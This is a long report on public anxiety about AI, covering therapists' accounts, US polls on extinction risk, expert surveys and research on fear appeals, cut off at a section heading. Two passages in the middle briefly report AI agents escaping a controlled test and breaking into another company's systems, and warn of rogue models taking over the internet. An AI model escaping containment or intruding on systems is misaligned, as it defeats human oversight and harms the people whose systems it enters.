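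Alkhalifah and colleagues recruited people through social media. Half were in their twenties, and about half were in health, science or engineering, so they do not represent the Saudi public. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because the answers to individual statements imply an average score of 9.6 but the group averages imply about 8.8.

One result is weak evidence of a connection with AI. The 26 people who strongly disagreed that AI might soon take their jobs averaged 5.85, while those who strongly agreed averaged 9.35. But this difference may arise because generally anxious people worry about both death and their jobs. A better study would give a random half of the participants the original test, without the words about AI, and compare the two groups' scores.

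### What therapists heard in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". Journalists asked therapists how clients were coping with such warnings. CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) quotes Jenny and Justin Matthews, who treat anxiety and have seen more clients worried about AI. Justin Matthews thinks much of the worry comes from uncertainty about jobs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي* reports that Candice Thompson's clients, mostly high achievers in the technology industry, worry about their careers and the future of humanity.

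Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, believes most distress about AI concerns more immediate matters than extinction. It also describes a psychiatrist, Tracy Foose, who felt a kind of "existential terror" after realising that someone could copy her face and voice so well that even she might believe the video was real. Her fear was about losing her identity rather than human extinction.

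Rachel Wood, a therapist who studies the psychological effects of technology, asked psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether their clients raised existential worries about AI. About half said yes, which could happen even if few clients raise such worries. If each psychologist had seen 70 clients and one client in 100 raised them, the chance that a psychologist had heard them at least once would be 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 51%. Psychologists who attend a workshop on AI may also be more likely to ask about it. Existential worries also include more than fear of extinction. Wood's own clients often grieve over irreversible change or wonder what they still have to offer.

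Surveys by companies that sell therapy are not much better evidence. Boston 25 News' *Survey* reports a finding by one such company, Thriveworks, that about one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety. The company benefits if people think they need help, and the anxiety could be about anything from losing a job to dealing with a customer service chatbot. To find out how many people have a disabling fear of extinction, researchers would have to ask a random sample about the fear and its effects on daily life.

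People also describe their distress online unprompted. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) used software to analyse 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. The most common problem was difficulty controlling one's own chatbot use, while fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risks. Both communities exist to discuss harm, so the posts can't show how common these problems and fears are among the public.

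### When worry becomes impairment

AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis. Jo treats it as a response to stress that can worsen existing problems, and advises clinicians to look at its effects. Warning signs include poor sleep, falling performance at work or college, withdrawal from other people and thoughts of suicide. Clinicians should also check whether the person avoids anything to do with AI, and whether they can still consider evidence against their beliefs.

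One woman's experience shows the difference between worry and impairment. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a 32-year-old mother of three small children in New Hampshire who has obsessive-compulsive disorder. After reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without consent, she thought about AI almost continuously for several days. She told a reporter that her mind tricks her into believing that constant thinking will somehow keep her safe. Someone else could agree with the same predictions and still sleep normally.

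Clinicians can measure this difference with general questionnaires such as the GAD-7, which asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had symptoms like uncontrollable worry, but not what the worry is about. The AI Anxiety Scale asks what people are afraid of but not whether the fear disrupts their lives, so a high score doesn't mean that someone is ill. Jo cites a study of 217 Romanian adults in which stress from AI technology accounted for about 12% of the variation in anxiety symptoms. The study measured both at the same time, so the anxiety may have caused some of the stress.

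Predictions that AI could end humanity can lead to anticipatory anxiety, which CBS News explains as worry about something that hasn't happened yet. Such worry often fades when the event arrives and turns out to be bearable, as when a nervous traveller takes a flight and lands safely. A person who fears extinction cannot test the fear this way, because they would expect ordinary days now whether or not disaster is coming in ten years.

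The sociologist Sherry Turkle compares distress about AI with depression over climate change. In both cases, she told the New York Times, people feel that something is deeply wrong but that action may be futile, "so the depression becomes diffuse", as The Week reports. The comparison fits in that one person has little power over either global problem. But people distressed about the climate can point to heatwaves and floods that have already happened, and they know that cutting emissions would help. Extinction by AI has no precedent, and experts disagree about how likely it is and what would prevent it, so someone who fears it may not know what to campaign for. Turkle's analogy doesn't show that the two kinds of distress last equally long or respond to the same treatment.

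### Which coping advice has evidence behind it

Jenny and Justin Matthews suggest reading less about AI, avoiding searches driven by fear, and concentrating on things one can control. For physical symptoms such as a tight chest, they recommend naming five things one can see, four one can feel, three one can hear, two one can smell and one to taste. These steps are easy to try and probably harmless, but CBS News cites no trials of them for anxiety about AI.

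Jo recommends more formal treatments, but acknowledges that few studies have tested treatments for AI anxiety. The best evidence comes from other conditions. Many randomised trials have found that cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, reduces the symptoms of anxiety disorders. CBT is therefore a sensible choice for someone with an anxiety disorder whose worries are about AI. It is less certain whether it would help someone who has no disorder but is convinced that extinction is likely.

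CBT includes exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. Jo suggests starting with easy tasks, such as having an AI tool summarise a document. This could help someone who is afraid of using AI at work, but it would do little for fear of extinction, and an impressive summary might make that fear worse.

Many experts also recommend learning more about AI. Jo cites research in which people who understood AI better were less anxious, but other results are less encouraging:

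- In the Turkish survey by Uğur and Dursun, AI users had more general AI anxiety than non-users (3.82 against 3.60). Anxiety also rose with willingness to learn about AI, with a correlation of 0.61. A second analysis that adjusted for other factors found the opposite relationship, and the two results are hard to reconcile.
- Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, surveyed 400 students in China. Anxious students had less confidence in their ability to use AI, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about it.
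- Kahraman and colleagues found only one study of training among the nine they reviewed. It measured anxiety before and after but had no control group, so anxiety might have fallen anyway.

The effect of learning about AI probably depends on what someone already believes. A person who thinks today's chatbots are secretly plotting against them may be relieved to learn how chatbots work, while someone who worries about superintelligence may learn that many of the people building AI share the worry.

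### Whether to treat the fear as a symptom

Some terms in this research imply that the fear is a mistake. A person who worries that AI will escape human control gets a higher score for "blindness". In the Turkish survey, people scored higher for "technoparanoia" if they agreed that AI is secretly monitoring society. But someone who agrees may be well informed, because governments do use software to select people for investigation without revealing all the criteria, as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions does.

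Therapy can make the same assumption. Jo says that clinicians must distinguish valid concerns from disorder, but also lists overestimating probabilities among the thinking errors that CBT should correct. A therapist would need a better estimate of the risk of extinction to say that a patient's is too high. Infobae reports that an Anthropic researcher recently put the chance that AI could kill all humans at more than 10%, and a therapist can't settle whether that estimate is right. Jo also suggests replacing the thought "AI will completely replace my job" with the thought that one's own judgment will remain crucial. That will be false for some patients, and those who find out may stop trusting the therapist.

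But therapists can treat distress without disputing the danger. Death is certain, and *Existential Approaches and Cognitive Behavior Therapy* describes it as the existential issue most studied in mental health research. Therapists can help people who fear death without denying that they will die. Meaning-centred psychotherapy, which Jo recommends for AI anxiety, began as a treatment for people with advanced cancer, many of whom were right to expect to die soon. The Week passes on a question that takes a similar approach: "What are the things I am not going to outsource to AI?" A patient can answer this without finding something that AI will never be able to do.

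The decision to offer treatment can therefore depend on how much someone is suffering rather than on whether they are right. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% but works, sleeps and enjoys their family doesn't need treatment, while someone who puts it at 0.1% but spends every night searching for news about it may need a lot of help. It would be unkind to refuse the second person treatment because the fear is reasonable, or to call the first person ill.

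The advice to focus on what one can control is harder to defend as a general rule. A therapist helped the woman in New Hampshire by reminding her that some things were beyond her control and that worrying about them would not help. The therapist was right about the worrying, but an individual who can't change AI policy alone may be able to do so with others, and a therapist who overlooks this could make a patient feel more powerless than they are. Jenny Matthews advises people to put their energy into what they can control until there is "more concrete, undeniable information". If the danger is real, that information might arrive too late to be of use. The experts quoted by The Week instead encourage people to do what they can in their own lives "or in public life", which could include writing to a legislator as well as getting enough sleep.

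## What polls show about fear of extinction and loss of control

Opinion polls use far more representative samples than most questionnaires on AI anxiety, and several pollsters now ask about extinction directly. Most of these polls come from the United States. They measure what people believe about the dangers of AI more than how much those beliefs upset them.

In 2026, the share of Americans who seemed to fear extinction ranged from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. About two weeks later, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

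Other results fall between these or below them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll by the research firm Public First for Politico, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* cites a figure of 62% from Reuters and the polling company Ipsos. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of voters told the magazine The Argument that extinction was likely. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* describes Chapman University's yearly survey, which ranks a long list of fears.

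| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question, in substance | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | Spring | Nationwide | How much does each of these things frighten you? | AI harming politics ranked 3rd, AI hurting the economy 7th |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | Likely 27% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
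| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 30 September–5 October | Registered voters | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | It could 62% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | How high is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | High 33% |

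In Chapman's results, AI was among Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time, though corrupt government officials still came first. These fears about AI were about elections and the economy, so the results don't belong in a ranking with the others.

### Concern, risk and likelihood

Quinnipiac's question is probably the easiest to agree with, because people can reasonably be concerned about a danger they consider unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might be very concerned, since 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. The question also contains two hedges, "could" and "potentially".

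Public First asked how large the risk is, but offered answers in words instead of numbers. People choose such words partly by how bad the outcome would be. Hardly anyone would call a 5% chance of rain significant, but nearly everyone would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. A person could therefore call the risk of extinction moderate while thinking extinction almost certainly won't happen.

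"Almost certain" is also ambiguous. Someone who chose it may have meant that AI almost certainly will destroy humanity, or only that it almost certainly could. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) adopted the stronger reading and reported that 17% think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Other outlets presented judgements about risk as emotions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described them as fear, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described them as terror.

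The option to say "don't know" may explain much of the gap between the Quinnipiac and Public First polls. About 15% of Public First's respondents chose none of the four levels of risk, whereas only 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Among those who did choose a level, 74% in each poll saw at least a moderate risk (63% out of 85% for Public First and 73% out of 98% for Quinnipiac). The two polls therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest, although the undecided might have split differently if pressed.

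The stronger answers are also fairly close together. In the autumn polls, 38% were very concerned, 37% thought the risk significant or almost certain, and 33% thought it high. About a third of Americans seem to have taken the danger very seriously, and roughly another third somewhat seriously. The Argument's 27% is lower, perhaps because "likely" is a stricter standard and perhaps because it polled people in early summer.

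Another result puts a rough upper limit on the share of people who expect AI to kill everyone within 20 years. In February 2026 Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults how AI would affect them personally over that period, and 31% expected the effect to be negative (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Anyone who expected extinction in that time should have been among them, apart from people who expected to die before it happened or had not thought it through. Many of the 31% presumably had more ordinary worries, such as losing a job.

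Adding a condition to a question can also raise the figures. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Respondents could agree with that even if they expected good safeguards, or if they were thinking of mass unemployment rather than extinction.

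Answers about what to do depend just as much on the choices offered. When Public First offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people in a YouGov poll from the same month wanted to stop AI completely. Many people who support a pause in one poll would probably choose a slowdown in another.

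### What the margin of error covers

A poll's margin of error describes how far a result may be from the truth because the pollster interviewed a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of people who give an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is largest when p is 0.5. For Public First's 2,064 respondents it is then 1.96 × √(0.25/2,064), or 0.0216, which is the 2.2 percentage points that the firm published. For an answer of 63% the margin is slightly smaller, so the true figure would probably be between 61% and 65%.

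Counting only the people who called the risk significant or almost certain lowers the figure from 63% to 37%, even though no one's answer has changed. This 26-point difference is about 12 times the margin of error. Counting only people who were very concerned would similarly lower Quinnipiac's headline figure from 73% to 38%.

The formula also leaves out some sources of error. It gives a margin of 2.8 points for Quinnipiac's sample, but Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* reports 3.5, which is the margin for a simple random sample of about 780 people. The difference is presumably an allowance for weighting, in which pollsters count some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population. Public First's published margin seems to include no such allowance.

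People who volunteer for online surveys may also differ from everyone else in ways that weighting can't correct. Pew Research Center (2025) reduces this problem by choosing residential addresses at random and inviting people who live there to join its panel. The ABC poll also used a panel that Ipsos recruits by random sampling. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, some questions went to only half the sample, which raised their margin of error from 2 points to 2.8. Even so, sampling error could explain only a small part of the 40-point difference between ABC's result and Quinnipiac's.

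### A study that found little fear

In March 2026 the psychology website PsyPost reported an apparently opposite finding. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of 402 Americans by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and they tended to be positive about AI's effects on society.

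Guingrich and Graziano collected these answers in June 2023, so the study can't show what Americans thought in 2026. They limited their conclusion to "this moment in time", but the headline published nearly three years later was in the present tense.

Age doesn't explain everything, because in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the month before the study, 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The two results can both be right, since someone may think AI could threaten civilisation without worrying that it will take over the world, just as most people know a large asteroid could hit the Earth but don't worry about it.

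The participants may also have been unusually relaxed about technology. Guingrich and Graziano recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and found that people more familiar with technology were more favourable towards AI. They also randomly assigned one group to spend at least ten minutes with a chatbot just before the survey. A pleasant conversation could have made some of that group less worried, but it could hardly explain the answers of people who went straight to the questions.

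### The warnings of September 2026

Landymore reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, another scientist at the company, agreed that the danger was serious. Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

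Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Kommersant's *Politico*, an article in Russian, summarises his argument that AI could otherwise outgrow people's ability to control it. The most immediate danger he described was that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue models might take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be a disaster but very different from extinction.

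Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a slowdown. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because of safety concerns. The warnings were easier to believe after OpenAI revealed that summer that its agents had escaped from a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. President Trump, however, called warnings about AI a "hoax".

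In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of 1,277 adults said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. In Public First's poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so many people seem to believe warnings from people they distrust. These views can be consistent, because a person may think an executive is sincere about the danger and trust that executive less for continuing to build the technology.

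### Whether fear rose

Public First began interviewing people on 13 September, just after Amodei's essay, and Quinnipiac started 11 days later. Neither has published an earlier result for the same question about extinction, so their figures can't show whether the warnings increased fear.

The Reuters/Ipsos question is a better test because the pollsters had asked it before. In October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA. Between the two polls, AI had become far more capable, OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, and several of the most powerful people in the industry had asked for a slowdown.

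The polls would almost certainly have shown a big rise. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives the August 2025 sample as 4,446 adults. If about 3,500 of them were voters and the October poll had only 1,000, chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than about 3.4 points. A real increase of five points would then probably have shown up, and one of ten points would have been very hard to miss.

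Other measures also moved little:

- In September, 53% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.
- In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% told AP-NORC, a polling centre, that it was developing too fast, as Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports. The two polls had different designs, so this is only a rough comparison.
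- The share telling Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the two samples were about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of nearly four points.

The 2023 poll suggests that fear has been high for a long time. Its 61% figure concerned civilisation rather than humankind, and adults rather than voters, so it isn't exactly comparable with later figures. But within six months of ChatGPT's release, most Americans were apparently willing to say that AI could be catastrophic. People who found the idea believable may have accepted it by then.

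The question does not distinguish degrees of worry. Someone who thought extinction was a remote possibility in 2025, but by October 2026 expected it within ten years, would have given the same answer both times. The warnings may therefore have made worried people much more worried without making many others worried. Pollsters could find out by asking for a probability, or by repeating a question with several levels, such as Quinnipiac's. It would still be hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of other news, so experiments that show a warning to only some people are useful.

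### Different kinds of control

Among polls on control over AI, Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* comes closest to measuring perceived control. It reports that most Americans feel they have little or no control over the use of AI in their own lives.

People probably have little control over how AI is used in their lives. 49% of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, but 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. People choose to open a chatbot, whereas search engines show the summaries unprompted. People can scroll past a summary, but they have much less choice about the software that an employer or a benefits office uses to make decisions about them.

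In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 67% of Americans agreed that AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. A person could agree with this statement without expecting machines to take over. They might expect AI to be like social media, which also had consequences that nobody could control.

People may also fear becoming dependent on AI. In the ABC poll, 62% saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, nearly twice as many as saw a high risk of extinction. So did 67% of adults under 50 and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Such a loss would resemble the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but most respondents were probably thinking of something more familiar, such as students who can no longer write an essay without help.

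Many Americans fear people misusing AI more than they fear AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News reports the same order. People in the larger group may feel just as powerless, since they have no more influence over a hostile government or a criminal gang than over a rogue machine. But they might want different remedies, because an off switch would do little to stop someone who wants to use the system for harm.

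Even so, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. The institute argues for stricter AI policy, and respondents could ask for a safety feature without giving anything up. The result shows broad support for human control in principle, but not how much people would sacrifice for it.

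Confidence in government is closer to response efficacy, the belief that a remedy would work. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten also lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. These people may think regulation could work but doubt that their own government can manage it. Few of the extinction polls measure this kind of doubt, although it may be a better indicator of powerlessness than the size of the perceived risk.

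The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay by a pollster, says that voters lean towards economic disruption as the bigger worry when they have to choose between that and AI falling out of human control. The pollster argues that the two worries are connected, because workers want to know who will benefit from what they produce. In focus groups, young Americans feared that AI was shifting power from workers to employers.

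### How countries differ

Good evidence on fear of extinction is scarcer outside the United States, but researchers have compared other fears of AI across countries. Dong, Conway and colleagues surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries for *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (2024). They asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

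Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at more than 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at less than 53. To test whether these differences were more than chance, Dong and colleagues created 20 imaginary countries by drawing people at random from the whole sample. For each occupation, the real countries differed far more than the imaginary ones. However, some of the variation could reflect how people in different cultures use a numerical scale, since a 70 in one country may express the same feeling as a 60 in another.

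People in every country ranked AI judges first or second among the six roles, while AI journalists came last or second to last in 17 countries. The high ranking of judges fits the evidence that people object most to automated decisions when they want someone to consider their circumstances.

Dong and colleagues proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the qualities the job needs. Participants rated how much each occupation requires eight traits, such as warmth and fairness, and how much AI could ever have them. Fear was only about one point lower for each requirement they thought AI could meet. The number of requirements met explained less than 1% of the variation between individual answers, but about 40% of the variation in average fear across countries and occupations.

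The explanation was least accurate for AI judges, which people feared more than it predicted. Perhaps people worry about having no way to appeal to an AI judge, or about the government that would install one, but the study didn't test either possibility.

None of this shows where people most fear extinction. A person can fear an AI judge because it might be unfair, without thinking it will kill anyone. The ranking also doesn't show which public feels most powerless, because Dong and colleagues did not ask whether people thought they could prevent AI from taking these jobs.

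The study found that people are poor judges of public opinion. Participants guessed how afraid most other people in their country were. Their guesses were close to their own level of fear but usually somewhat higher, so in all 20 countries more than half of the guesses were above the true average. Offering a reward for accuracy in Britain and South Korea made no significant difference.

### What AI researchers think

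The research organisation AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of experts in 2023. It invited about 20,000 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (about 14%) responded, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of the respondents gave 5% or more.

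This does not mean that researchers think there is a 5% chance of extinction. The question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Half of the respondents gave less than 5%, and the researchers who did not respond may have had different views. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suggested that junior researchers and people keen to have their voices heard were more likely to reply. She also objected that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

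Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey. For some questions, respondents had to assume that a machine able to outperform humans at every task would eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. Dietterich also doubted that many people analyze the risks carefully before answering. Tim van Erven took part but later regretted it because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen.

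Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from supporters of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, replied that her colleagues held varied views and that she had written at length about the arguments against extinction. She thought there should be at least one survey of whether researchers believed in the risk. The objections are good reasons to distrust the exact figure of 5%, but weaker reasons to think that hardly any researchers take the risk seriously, since even if the sample was biased, well over a thousand of the 2,778 respondents put the risk at 5% or more.

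A survey from University College London seems to contradict this. Karanam describes the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (autumn 2025). More than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries took part, and the team analysed 3,718 answers to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

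Karanam calls this a corrective to media hype, but the two surveys measured different things. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake videos, which already exist. The question also allowed related worries to fall into separate categories. Another 4.0% mentioned aligning or controlling AI, 2.0% advanced AI and 1.0% disempowerment. Together with existential risk, these total at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use alone.

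The public and the experts may therefore disagree less than one would think from the headlines. Quinnipiac's respondents were also more worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own, and in the ABC poll extinction came last among the five risks that ABC News lists. None of the American polls on extinction asked for a percentage, so nobody can say whether the public's estimate is higher than the researchers'. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might well have called it "moderate" in Public First's poll.

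Both surveys of researchers also took place before the incidents and warnings of 2026. Hubinger works on these systems every day, but his estimate of more than 10% is one person's judgement, and employees of a company founded to make AI safe may be unusually worried about it. A new survey would need to ask researchers and the public the same questions, ask about extinction and disempowerment separately, and specify a period such as the next ten years.

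## How warnings change beliefs and support for regulation

In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of a warning by choosing at random who sees it. To increase support for regulation, a warning usually has to get people's attention, make the danger seem real or frightening, and convince them that some remedy is worthwhile. It can easily do one of these things and fail at the next.

Fear can also rise without a matching rise in perceived risk. *When information security depends on font size* describes an experiment with almost 1,500 participants. Those who saw a prominent warning about a serious computer threat were more afraid and more inclined to protect themselves than those who saw a less noticeable warning about a milder threat, but they didn't feel significantly more vulnerable. Because the warning's prominence and the threat's severity changed together, the comparison can't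 show which of them caused the fear.

### Danger control and fear control

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why some frightening messages work and others fail. According to the model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely they are to suffer it. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider efficacy, which means whether the recommended remedy would work and whether they could carry it out.

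When threat and efficacy both seem high, people try to deal with the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Witte called this danger control. When the threat seems high and efficacy low, people deal with their fear instead. They may stop reading or decide the writer is exaggerating. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, describes this second response, known as fear control, as a form of reactance, which is resistance to being pushed.

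Extinction warnings seem to combine a very high threat with very low efficacy, so the model predicts that many people will avoid them. A smoker who sees a picture of diseased lungs can call a helpline the same day, but someone who reads that superintelligence may kill everyone has no comparable option, because they can't protect only themselves and experts disagree about what would help.

A warning that doesn't say how people can effectively respond to a threat doesn't necessarily make them feel helpless. Witte expected them to rely on their experience and existing beliefs instead. Most smokers, for example, already know that quitting helps. Beliefs about AI are more pessimistic, since two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in their government to regulate it.

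### Whether efficacy makes the difference

A proper test of the model needs four groups of people, because both threat and efficacy have to vary. Let T₁ and T₀ stand for a strong and a weak threat, and E₁ and E₀ for high and low efficacy. If T₁E₁ is the average response to a strong threat with high efficacy, and so on, the interaction between threat and efficacy is

(T₁E₁ − T₀E₁) − (T₁E₀ − T₀E₀)

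The first bracket is the effect of threat when efficacy is high, and the second is its effect when efficacy is low. The model predicts that the first is positive and the second is zero or negative.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, found six studies that varied both factors in this way and measured what people did afterwards. They expressed the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). These results fit Witte's prediction, but they come from only six studies.

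A much larger analysis is less favourable to the model. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 people and found an average effect of 0.29 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. At that size, the average person who saw a warning agrees with its advice more strongly than about 61% of people who didn't see it. The effect was 0.43 for warnings with a statement about efficacy and 0.21 for warnings without one. Warnings therefore still worked without such a statement, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they reliably backfired.

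This is evidence against the strict version of the model, but it is a weaker test than the six factorial studies. The figures of 0.43 and 0.21 come mostly from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. If a comparison group saw no message, the experiment measured T₁E₁ − T₀E₀, which combines the effects of the threat and the reassurance.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, tested whether warnings have more effect when they say that the remedy works or that people can carry it out. Across 158 comparisons, warnings had an effect of 0.35 on intentions and behaviour if they said that the remedy works, and 0.18 if they did not. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference (0.29 with this information and 0.31 without).

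Self-efficacy may still matter, because researchers have rarely tested it alone. Of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín used, only one, a 1987 study of exercise, varied the two kinds of efficacy information separately. Its results don't fit any of the theories. Tannenbaum and colleagues' figures for the study show that the threat raised women's intentions to exercise most when it came with no efficacy information (1.42) and not at all when it came with self-efficacy information alone (−0.11). But each figure is based on only 40 women and could easily be wrong by 0.6.

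All this evidence transfers poorly to AI. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis were about health. For messages about the environment and society, where one person's action achieves little, as with AI, the effect was only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for similar topics, but they counted attitudes as well as intentions and behaviour. Warnings about shared problems may therefore change opinions more than plans, although both figures come from only a dozen or so samples.

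In 21 samples that allowed a comparison, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (*d* = −0.05). Fear is easy to produce. In the 71 samples that measured it, warnings raised it by one standard deviation, over three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Behaviour is the hardest of these to change, and researchers measure it least. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found just one that checked whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

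### Five studies of warnings about AI

Researchers have only recently begun to test warnings about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with news headlines. An Oxford master's dissertation compared a fearful, a hopeful and a mixed article about catastrophic risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience of a talk at Harvard. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about wording, but some participants were given articles about AI's dangers. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told people that AI might soon take their jobs, in an experiment whose abstract appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

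| Study | Participants | Warning | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in the US and UK | Five headlines with short introductions | Other headlines, or none |
| Oxford dissertation | 1,200 Americans | One article | A control group |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a public event | A talk, conversation and questions lasting about an hour | The same people beforehand |
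| Hou and colleagues | 97 Americans, out of 815 in the whole study | Extracts from three articles | The same people beforehand |
| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 US adults | A forecast of job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | No forecast |

### How far beliefs move

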